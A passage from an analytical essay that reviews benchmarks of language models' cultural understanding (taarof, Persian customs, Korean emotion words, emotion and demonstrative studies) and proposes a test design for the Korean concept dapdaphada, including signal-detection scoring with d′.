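Fine-tuning raised the score on the taarof scenarios by 21.8 percentage points and DPO raised it by 42.3, though Sadr and colleagues summarise these gains as percentages. The number of correct replies rose by 59 per cent with fine-tuning and by 114 per cent with DPO. Putting twelve worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised the score from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent.

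A model could get many taarof scenarios right just by learning to refuse politely. If Llama 3 had learned only that, it should have done worse after training on the scenarios that call for directness. It did slightly better on them, which is evidence against a blanket habit of refusing. But the improvement was only two replies with DPO and four with fine-tuning, and the 27 scenarios come in sets of three variations, so they cover about nine distinct situations. The test scenarios also cover the same types of taarof as the training ones, so Llama 3 could have learned several narrower habits, such as insisting on paying whenever someone mentions a bill and saying yes whenever someone wants an opinion on food.

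Some of the model's replies do look like stock phrases. In one scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and the user offers to pay. After DPO, the model correctly insisted on paying, but told the friend, "You're a guest in our home." The judge accepted the reply. The trained models also made mistakes where taarof requires leaving something unsaid, and a stock phrase would not help. In another scenario, a grandfather asks his grandson about a holiday destination, and the grandson should let his elder speak first. The model immediately suggested the Caspian Sea or Persepolis.

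The DPO result of 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' 81.8, may also overstate the model's ability. The model scored only 68.4 per cent on the scenarios it had trained on, which suggests that the test result was partly luck. GPT-4 both wrote some of the model replies used in training and marked the results, so Llama 3 may have learned the kind of phrasing that GPT-4 marks highly.

A tester could check whether a model understands a concept or has only learned a habit by changing one detail of a scene so that the right reply changes too. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. The role-plays by Sadr and colleagues ask for a single reply, so most of them can't show whether a model knows when to stop refusing. One comes close, with a host who has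 already offered chocolate a couple of times to a guest who is full and has declined. The host says, "I won't take no for an answer," and the guest should now accept out of respect, even without meaning to eat it. A non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!" A model that refuses out of habit would also get this wrong, even if it refused more politely.

The tester could also move the boss's coffee to an office in Toronto. If the trained model still declined at first, it would have learned to turn down coffee without learning whose custom this is. The tester might also ask whether the taxi driver expects his fare, or what he would think of a passenger who thanked him and left. Llama 3 was trained only on replies, so correct answers to these questions would be better evidence that it grasps the concept than another well-phrased refusal. Sadr and colleagues report no tests of this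 kind on the trained models.

### Results from newer models

The taarof study tested five models from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the scores as a clear demonstration that models default to Western directness. Two related benchmarks from 2026 include somewhat newer models and are relevant to the difference between a concept and a habit.

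Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. In each pair, one person follows the custom and another breaks it in a way that would seem normal elsewhere. For example, one person stands when elders arrive, and another stays seated to be comfortable. They tested seven fairly small open models. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 per cent of the statements that followed a custom but rejected only 31 per cent of those that broke one. Qwen2 7B accepted 84 per cent and rejected 19 per cent, an average of 51.5, compared with 50 for a model that accepted every statement.

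Extra training on Persian text made this problem worse in one comparison. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 per cent of the proper behaviour and rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2, its Persian-trained version, accepted 91 per cent and rejected 30 per cent. The average of the two scores fell from 68 to 60.5, so Dorna2 was much more likely to accept either kind of behaviour and somewhat worse at telling them apart. If the researchers had tested only proper behaviour, Dorna2 would have looked much better than Llama.

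The same study found that the models averaged 76.7 per cent on factual questions about Persian culture and 55.4 per cent on scenario questions. Sakhaeirad and colleagues read the 21-point gap as a failure to apply what the models know. They may be right, but the two sets of questions cover different things. In their printed example, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the expected explanation is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model could fail that question because it didn't know this.

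*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models pick the customary behaviour with how often they follow it in their own advice, using 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to set it aside and open it later. Qwen-3.5-27B, the newest of the three models tested, picked the customary behaviour from two options 87.3 per cent of the time. When it gave advice in its own words, two other models judged that 74.5 per cent of its answers followed the custom.

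Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended answers. Guessing may explain most of the difference. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses between two options for the rest, it chooses correctly in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the scenarios. For a score of 87.3 per cent, *k* is 74.6 per cent, almost exactly the share of good advice. The same calculation gives 67.4 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, which gave good advice 63.2 per cent of the time, and 51.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which did so 58.2 per cent of the time.

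In another condition, the prompt stated a false custom, for instance that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of good advice fell to 42.9 per cent for Qwen and below 18 per cent for the other two models. Training on examples with false customs raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent, even for countries absent from the training examples. The trained models did only slightly worse than before when the stated custom was true, so distrust of whatever custom the prompt stated can't fully explain the improvement. The taarof study made a similar check with 27 scenarios, and a larger set would make its result much more convincing.

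### Feelings that have a name in Korean

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that taarof is too narrow to measure how well a model fits a culture. The objection is fair, but a narrow test is well suited to checking whether a model has one particular concept, because the tester can write many scenes for it. The results may not carry over to other concepts, and concepts about feelings are harder to test than concepts about social acts such as offering coffee.

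Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two Korean emotion words that have no direct English equivalent. They describe *jeong* as a deep bond that grows through shared experience and mutual care, and *han* as a mixture of suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing rooted in Korean history. They wrote 40 Korean dialogues for each word and asked the models to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of 34.

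When the list gave only the words *jeong* and *han*, the models almost never chose them correctly. Adding a note that these emotions were uniquely Korean helped, and adding definitions from a Korean dictionary helped most. Even then, the best results were 17.7 per cent for *jeong* and 13.5 per cent for *han*. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models were matching words without really understanding the two feelings.

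The scores are low, but the list of labels made the task difficult because it also included "caring", "grateful", "sentimental", "sad" and "devastated". A model that chose "caring" for a dialogue about *jeong* got no credit, although the other dialogues in the study could have several correct labels. The models identified even ordinary emotions in Korean dialogues only 32.7 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues give no figure for how often Korean speakers would choose *jeong* from the same list. The dictionary definition was little help either. Translated into English, it describes *jeong* as a feeling that arises in one's heart, or a feeling of love or affinity, and leaves out the shared history that the researchers consider essential.

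The models may also have used the new labels in the wrong places. Adding the 80 dialogues and two labels lowered average accuracy on the Korean set from 32.7 to 29.3 per cent. Getting all 80 wrong would have lowered it only to 30.8, so the models must also have mislabelled some ordinary dialogues they had previously got right, perhaps by calling them *jeong* or *han*. The number of extra mistakes is small, though, and could be due to chance.

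Lee and colleagues also had the models reply to the speakers. On someone's birthday, an empathetic Korean reply might be to ask whether they had seaweed soup that morning, which is a tradition. Four Korean speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of the replies from 1 to 5. EXAONE, a model with a lot of Korean in its training data, averaged 3.71, while Llama 3.1, which is about the same size, averaged 2.94. Claude did best with 4.64.

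The researchers argue that better Korean alone can't explain EXAONE's advantage, but their scale for cultural appropriateness also marks down grammatical errors, so fluent Korean would have raised the model's score. EXAONE was also no better than Llama 3.1 at identifying the emotions in the Korean dialogues, which is surprising if it had a better grasp of Korean feelings.

### The same event and different feelings

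People can also share a list of emotions but disagree about which one a situation produces. White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, while people elsewhere may find them peaceful or festive. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CEDAR, from situations like this. It has 1,566 scenes, 400 of them with pictures, in each of seven languages, or 10,962 items in total. The model has to choose which of 14 emotions the person in the scene would feel. At least five native speakers of each language chose the answers for that language, so the same scene can have different correct answers in Arabic and Japanese.

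Dai and colleagues tested 17 models. On the scenes without pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 47.3 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8 per cent in English and 29.6 per cent in Japanese. These scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison, which the paper doesn't provide. With 14 emotions to choose from and as few as five voters, native speakers would often disagree with the winning answer too.

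Accuracy alone also can't show whether a model adjusts to the culture. A model that always gave English speakers' answers might get a middling score in every other language, and so might one that made unrelated mistakes. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* examined four models on CEDAR and found that similarly low scores in Swahili could come from quite different kinds of failure. Dai and colleagues found a more revealing pattern in the Japanese text scenes, where the models chose sadness or embarrassment about 20 percentage points less often than Japanese speakers did. The other languages showed no such pattern. A useful test would take the scenes on which two communities disagree and count how often a model's answer changes in the same direction as theirs.

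Prompting in the scene's own language didn't reliably help. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5 per cent with Japanese prompts, 44.1 with English and 39.3 with Arabic. With taarof, by contrast, prompting in Persian did help.

How the researchers chose scenes limits what CEDAR can find. They had three language models predict the emotion in each language and kept only the scenes for which the predictions differed between languages. Human speakers then supplied the final answers. If Koreans and Americans would react differently to a scene but none of the models predicted this, the scene would probably have been thrown out, even though such scenes are the most important ones for a test of missing concepts.

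### Familiar words with different conventions

English and Chinese both have words for "this" and "that", so a lexical gap cannot explain any difference in how people use them. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) collected 6,400 answers about social scenes from 160 English and 160 Chinese speakers. In one scene, the participant takes the role of Ava, who stands at one end of a long table with Irie at the other. One plate of fruit is near Ava, one is near Irie and one is in the middle. Somebody says to eat "this plate" or "that plate", and somebody does. The participant is then asked which fruit is left.

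By the usual definition, "this" is near the speaker and "that" is far away. If you say "that plate", the plate near Irie should be gone, leaving yours and the middle one. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that fit this definition, and the second is the percentage that fit the reverse, as if the plate at the other end were gone.

| Instruction | English speakers | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1 in English | GPT-5.1 in Chinese |
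|---|---|---|---|---|
| You say "this plate" | 76.5 / 17.5 | 84.5 / 10.5 | 72 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| You say "that plate" | 81.5 / 18.5 | 52.0 / 44.5 | 30 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
| Irie says "this plate" | 62.5 / 37.0 | 86.0 / 9.5 | 60 / 0 | 70 / 0 |
| Irie says "that plate" | 64.0 / 33.5 | 53.0 / 45.0 | 30 / 0 | 48 / 0 |

English speakers mostly followed the definition when they were the speaker, but about a third kept to their own point of view when Irie spoke. Chinese speakers switched easily to Irie's point of view for "this", but split almost evenly over the Chinese word for "that", whoever was speaking. Wang and colleagues link this to a greater tolerance of ambiguity in Chinese conversation, where speakers leave more to the context.

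None of the five models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced either pattern. Depending on the model and the question, between 12 and 84 per cent of their answers were "all of the above", which people almost never chose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recognise that "this" and "that" exclude each other. The answer could also be a hedge, chosen when a model can't identify which plate the speaker meant. When the speaker said "that plate of yours" or something similar, Claude's share of expected answers in English rose from 34 to 80 per cent. Either explanation fits this rise, because the extra words make it clear which plate is meant.

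Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reason in an English way in both languages, but GPT-5.1's answers suggest a different explanation. Apart from its hedges and incomplete answers, it kept to the definition, and it never gave the reverse pair of plates in either language. The Chinese speakers, by contrast, often reversed "that", and the English speakers often reversed both words when Irie was talking. GPT-5.1 seems to have learned the dictionary definitions of "this" and "that" but not how either group of speakers departs from them.

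The comparison puts models at a disadvantage because it sets repeated answers from one model against the spread of answers from 40 different people. A Chinese speaker who always took "that" to mean the far plate would also fail to match an even split, but this wouldn't show that she lacked the concept. It would be fairer to compare each model's full set of answers with each individual speaker's, to see whether any speaker answered as the model did.

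## Telling a missing concept from other causes of failure

Suppose a model uses *dapdaphada* to describe how the woman whose savings offer closed an hour ago feels, and every Korean speaker in the test says she doesn't feel that way. The model may lack the concept, but at least five other things could have caused the answer. A tester can check for each by changing one part of the question and asking again.

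| Explanation | How it could lead to the wrong answer | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model doesn't know that a closed offer stays closed | Supplies the fact |
| Weak command of the language | It misreads the Korean sentence about the offer | Asks about an ordinary feeling in the same language |
| Access failure | It learned the word's limits from Korean text but doesn't use them in English | Asks the same question in Korean |
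| Default towards Western manners | It answers as if the woman were American | States that she is Korean |
| Faulty item | The scene doesn't make clear whether she can still get the offer | Has Korean speakers answer it too |

### Supplying what the model may not know

*SAGE*, the benchmark introduced in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, tests what happens when a prompt supplies the missing knowledge. Four academics, from fields such as conceptual history and intercultural sociology, made the final choice of its 210 Chinese concepts and about as many Spanish ones. Their category "cultural vacancy" covers concepts with no counterpart in the other culture, such as the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a destined tie between people, which they say one shouldn't simply equate with the Spanish *destino* (destiny).

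The questions describe a scene, such as a wedding or a discussion after a film, without naming the concept. Seven models answered with no help, after reading a one-sentence definition of the concept, and after reading a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. The table gives the average scores in Chinese for four of the models, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No help | One-sentence definition | Detailed explanation |
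|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

GPT-4o had the highest unaided average in either language, 0.41. Its Spanish average rose from 0.40 to 0.75 with a definition and to 0.81 with an explanation.

The researchers conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. GPT-4o's scores fit this conclusion, because a one-sentence definition helped almost as much as a detailed explanation. DeepSeek-R1's scores fit less well. If the model had the knowledge and only failed to retrieve it, the definition should have helped more. It may instead have learned the concept from the detailed explanation, or found the answer there. In the example the researchers print, every model failed until the prompt explained what the concept meant in that scene,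 which nearly gives the answer away.

A definition also tells the model both which concept is relevant and what it means. Giving some models only the name would have separated these effects. If the name alone had raised GPT-4o's score to 0.85, that would have been strong evidence that GPT-4o already had the concepts. The researchers break down the scores by subject, such as ethics or religion, but not by whether a concept has a counterpart, so it's unclear whether the concepts without one were harder.

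### Changing the language

Changing the language of a prompt can reveal an access failure. For instance, the larger models in the taarof study did much better in Persian. In *PERCUL*, Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in the other direction by translating Persian questions into English.

Their 592 multiple-choice questions are about short stories that hint at something in Persian culture without naming it. In one, a girl tells her mother that she came first in an exam. Her mother fetches a small container, and fragrant smoke fills the room as she circles her daughter and silently recites a prayer. The correct answer is that the mother burned *espand*, seeds that many Iranians burn to ward off the evil eye. One wrong option is that she lit an incense stick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of any model, 81.7 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for people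 without special expertise.

Translating the questions from Persian into English lowered the accuracy of the leading models by 6.6 to 14.5 per cent, although models trained mainly on English might be expected to do better in English. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English. About 19 per cent of the translations were correct but had lost a cultural nuance, such as the significance of respecting bread. About 27 per cent contained errors. For example, Persian has different words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar, and all three were translated as "sugar bowl". The other 54 per cent were accurate, but Claude still answered those questions wrongly.

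That 54 per cent looks like access failure, because the English story contained the same information and Claude had already shown it could answer. However, rewording a question changes some of a model's answers even within the same language. The researchers could have measured this effect by rewording the stories in Persian and counting how many of Claude's correct answers became wrong.

Asking in the local language can also help and hurt at the same time. A model may have learned more about Korea from Korean text but still read Korean less well than English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these effects in 79 models and 13 languages, including Korean. They asked culture-specific questions and culture-free ones, each in English and in the local language, and calculated

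knowledge gap = (L − E on culture-specific questions) − (L − E on culture-free questions)

where L and E are a model's ability in the local language and in English. The second bracket measures how much the model loses just by working in the local language. Subtracting it leaves any advantage that the local language has for cultural questions in particular.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't simply subtract percentages, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability θ minus the question's difficulty b:

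P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For the group of languages that includes Korean, Hindi, Persian, Polish and Dutch, the average difference between the local language and English was −0.76 on culture-free questions and −0.07 on culture-specific ones. A model with a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in English would therefore have about a 32 per cent chance in the local language if the question is culture-free, and 48 per cent if it is culture-specific. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives a knowledge gap of about 0.7 in favour of the local language, although the models' raw scores on culture-specific questions are still slightly higher in English. Across all the languages, the gap favoured the local language in 98 per cent of model-language pairs.

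Zhang and colleagues infer that when models do worse in a local language, it is usually because their command of the language is weak, not because they lack cultural knowledge. But the knowledge gap only compares how well a model can access cultural knowledge in two languages. A model that knew little about Korea would still have a positive gap if it showed slightly more of that knowledge in Korean than its general command of Korean would predict.

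The way the questions were assembled may also inflate the knowledge gap. The culture-free questions come from a benchmark translated from English, while the culture-specific ones were written in the local language and translated into English. Each set therefore has its original wording in the language where models are assumed to have an advantage on it. If translation makes questions harder, it would widen the gap even for a model with no special access to local knowledge. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

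Uzor and colleagues found less benefit from using the local language in their study of Igbo culture. They had eight models explain the answers to 59 questions in their own words, and a linguist scored each explanation's cultural accuracy from 0 to 2. Asking in Igbo instead of English did not significantly change accuracy for six of the models, but it significantly lowered the quality of the writing for five. Uzor and colleagues conclude that most of the gaps in knowledge are already present in English, and that the models' weak Igbo is a separate problem.

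The six models averaged about 0.1 or less for accuracy, so their scores had little room to fall, but they could have risen and didn't. Weak Igbo may have hidden some of what several of these models knew, though probably not in the case of GPT-4o mini, which got full marks for language quality throughout but averaged only 0.06 for accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo, so testing it only in English would have underestimated what it knew.

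On multiple-choice versions of the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time, but the linguist rated only 2.3 per cent of its explanations fully correct. Zhang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so the cultural knowledge they detected may be enough to recognise an answer but not to produce one.

### Knowing the user's culture but not using it

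A model can have learned a convention and correctly infer that the user follows it, but still answer according to another one. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement. In one test conversation, a user asks a chatbot about a picture of a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The user mentions a name and phone number that suggest a particular country, and the model should give the temperature in the unit used there.

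The models identified the right country about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They chose the right units much less often, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the strongest models, but smaller models still had trouble.

This is good evidence that a model can have the knowledge it needs without applying it. But units are conventions. Once a model knows that the user is French, it needs only one more fact to choose Celsius, whereas a model that knows a user is Korean must still interpret her situation to decide whether it is *dapdaphada*. An instruction to reason in steps might therefore correct the model's choice of units without helping it recognize the feeling.

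Miao and colleagues also tested what models do when they have no clues about the user. When asked for the user's country, the models most often said it was unknown, and when they guessed, they most often chose the United States. They mostly gave prices in US dollars, but measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use in everyday life. Their default therefore mixed conventions from different countries. Before blaming a wrong answer on a Western default, a tester should find out what the model does when the question has no cultural setting.

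Asking in the local language doesn't always change the default. When Miao and colleagues translated questions about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered in US dollars 29 per cent of the time if the language was the only clue.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) varies both the language of the prompt and whether the prompt states the culture. Stating the culture significantly improved performance on cultural tasks, which suggests that the models had knowledge they weren't using. It also made their open-ended answers more uniform and stereotyped. With *dapdaphada*, a model told that the woman is Korean might use the word more often, but apply it to the lapsed offer as readily as to the blocked login. A tester who counted only the correct uses would mistake this for an improvement.

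### Faulty questions and faulty scoring

Sometimes the test itself causes the failure. GPT-OSS 20B scored only 45.9 per cent on Uzor and colleagues' multiple-choice questions in their standard condition. The model reasons at length before answering, and it often reached the researchers' limit on output length before giving an answer. These empty responses counted as wrong. Over the whole multiple-choice test, 60.5 per cent of its responses were empty, but 97.0 per cent of the answers it did give were correct.

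An implausibly low score can reveal that a model is failing to give usable answers. PersianMind, a model adapted for Persian, scored 3.3 per cent on PERCUL, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. For most of the questions, it responded that the answer wasn't among the options. The smallest Llama model in SAGE averaged 0.04 in Chinese without help. About a fifth of the SAGE questions are true-or-false, so guessing on those alone would give about 0.10. SAGE counts missing answers as wrong, so a definition may have raised some models' scores partly by getting them to answer at all.

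The order of the options can also affect a model's score. Four of the eight models in the Igbo study did significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the options, and a gap in their knowledge of Igbo culture would not explain that drop.

A tester can find faulty questions by having people answer them. Miao and colleagues recruited people who had lived in the relevant countries to answer in the chatbot's place, and 91 per cent of their answers used the expected units, which shows that the clues were usually sufficient. If most models and several native speakers give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the tester should check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the models.

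### A full test for *dapdaphada*

A test of a single concept can combine these comparisons. In a hypothetical design, Korean speakers write short scenes, and ten other Korean speakers judge whether *dapdaphada* fits each one. They continue until at least nine of the ten agree on 50 scenes that fit and 50 near misses. Bilingual speakers then translate the scenes into English and check that the same judgments still hold.

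Each near miss should remove one part of the concept. In the lapsed-offer scene, no obstacle remains. In another scene, the father can't log in, but his daughter doesn't mind because she is only keeping him company. In a third, he logs in without trouble but annoys her by humming.

The tester then takes the model through six steps:

1. Define: the model explains *dapdaphada* in English.
2. Sort: it reads each scene in English and says whether a Korean speaker would use the word for how the person feels.
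3. Respond: the person in the scene asks the model for advice without naming the feeling. Korean speakers mark the replies, because model judges often miss cultural mistakes.
4. Add a gloss: the model sorts the scenes again with a short definition in the prompt.
5. Switch to Korean: it sorts and responds again in Korean.
6. Check the basics: in both languages, it answers questions about what happened in each scene and whether the person feels something that both languages have a word for, such as relief.

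The tester must run the respond step in separate conversations, so that the model hasn't just seen the word. The tester should also run it once more, adding a sentence that says the person is Korean. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of failure.

| Explanation | Sorting in English | Sorting with a gloss | Sorting in Korean | Advice in English | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
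| Missing fact | Wrong only where the fact matters | Same errors | Same errors | Wrong only where the fact matters | Supplying the fact corrects the errors |
| Weak Korean | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Basic questions also go wrong in Korean |
| Access failure in English | Wrong | Better | Right | Wrong | Basic questions go right in both languages |
| Western default | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Saying that the person is Korean helps |
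| Faulty items | Wrong on particular scenes | Little change | Wrong on the same scenes | Varies | Other Korean speakers also reject the key |
| Missing concept | Wrong on near misses | Better where the gloss settles the case | Wrong on near misses | Fits ordinary frustration | Basic questions go right in both languages |

The table has no column for defining the word because a model could define it correctly in every row. The last row is the best evidence of a missing concept. In that row, the model understands the scenes and reads Korean well enough to answer ordinary questions about them, but in both languages it treats *dapdaphada* as frustration.

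Real results will be harder to interpret because several causes can operate at once. If a model lacks the concept and also reads Korean badly, it will fail nearly everything in Korean, and the tester won't be able to tell how much each cause contributed. The tester would need to repeat the test with a model that reads Korean better.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Sorting produces two kinds of success, accepting real cases and rejecting near misses. The hit rate, H, is the share of real cases that the model accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of near misses that it accepts. Here are two invented models:

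| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases accepted (H) | 90% | 80% |
| Near misses accepted (F) | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy when half the scenes are near misses | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy when one scene in ten is a near miss | 84% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 1.68 |

Model A answers yes to almost everything. In a test with few near misses, it scores higher on accuracy than Model B, although it is much worse at telling the two kinds of scene apart. Accuracy therefore depends partly on the mixture of scenes the tester chose.

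Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate the ability to tell things apart from a general willingness to say yes. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 0.52 for 70 per cent and about 1.28 for 90 per cent. Model A's d′ is therefore 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Model B's is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

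The idea is that every scene gives the model some impression of how well the word fits, and the model says yes if the impression is strong enough. Real cases give stronger impressions on average than the other scenes, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in both groups form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their centres. If the model starts saying yes to weaker impressions, it will have more hits and more false alarms, but its d′ will stay the same. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell the groups apart.

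In the Persian customs study by Sakhaeirad and colleagues, Dorna2, the Persian-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 7.5 points lower than the original. But d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, fell only from about 0.94 to 0.82. Most of the drop in the average therefore came from Dorna2's greater readiness to accept any behaviour.

With 50 cases and 50 near misses, each d′ in the invented example has a standard error of about 0.3. That is small enough to suggest that Model B is better than Model A, but too large to rank models whose scores are close. Testers should also calculate a d′ for each Korean judge, using the other judges' verdicts as the answer key, and compare the models' scores with the judges'.

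A tester can also apply Zhang and colleagues' subtraction to d′. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on *dapdaphada* in English and 0.9 in Korean, but on relief it scores 2.4 in English and 1.8 in Korean. Switching to Korean raises its score on *dapdaphada* by 0.1 and lowers its score on relief by 0.6, which gives *dapdaphada* a relative advantage of 0.7. The model has probably learned something about the word from Korean text. But its grasp of the concept is still poor despite the large relative advantage, because with a d′ of 0.9 it would get about a third of the scenes wrong even with the best possible threshold for saying yes.

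### When a gloss repairs the answers

Suppose Model A reads a one-sentence gloss of *dapdaphada* and then sorts the scenes as well as Model B. Model A may have already had the concept and lacked only the word, as sometimes happens. In PERCUL, Claude answered a few questions correctly only in English, because the translator had added short explanations, such as that a *tombak* is a type of Persian drum. Claude presumably already knew what a drum was and needed only to connect it with the Persian word.

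The gloss for *dapdaphada* could have helped in other ways. It might have taught the model a concept it lacked, as a gloss can teach an English reader. Or the model might have checked each scene against the words of the gloss without grasping anything beyond them.

The near misses can help distinguish these possibilities. The gloss rules out the humming father, since he isn't preventing anything, but it leaves the lapsed offer unclear. If the gloss improves the model's answers only on scenes like the humming father, the model may just be following the definition. If its answers on scenes like the lapsed offer also move closer to those of Korean speakers, it must have learned where the boundary lies from something other than the gloss. That would be good evidence that the model already had much of the concept and that the gloss helped it connect the word to it.

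The tester could also give the same gloss to an invented word, such as "mobbish". If the model sorts the scenes equally well for "mobbish" and *dapdaphada*, its earlier exposure to the Korean word isn't helping. If it does better with *dapdaphada*, the word adds something the gloss leaves out. Part of the difference might come from a general difficulty with invented words, like the one models had with "fep" and "wug" in the family problems. The tester could measure that difficulty by repeating the comparison with an ordinary word, such as "relieved", and an invented word given the same definition.

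If the gloss did teach the model the concept, the model arguably has it, but only for the rest of that conversation, and will need the gloss again next time. A developer could put the gloss into every prompt, which might be enough for sorting. Advice is harder, because a woman who describes the phone call with her father may never use the word, so the model has to notice that the concept applies. The tester should repeat the respond step with the gloss as one entry in a long list of Korean words. If the advice doesn't improve, the model can use the concept only when someone points it out.

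When a gloss doesn't help, the result is also hard to interpret. The dictionary definition of *jeong* that Lee and colleagues gave their models left out the shared history that the researchers considered essential, so a model might have understood the definition and still failed. Before concluding that a model can't learn *dapdaphada* from an explanation, a tester should try a longer one, with examples and near misses chosen by Korean speakers, and test the model on different scenes.
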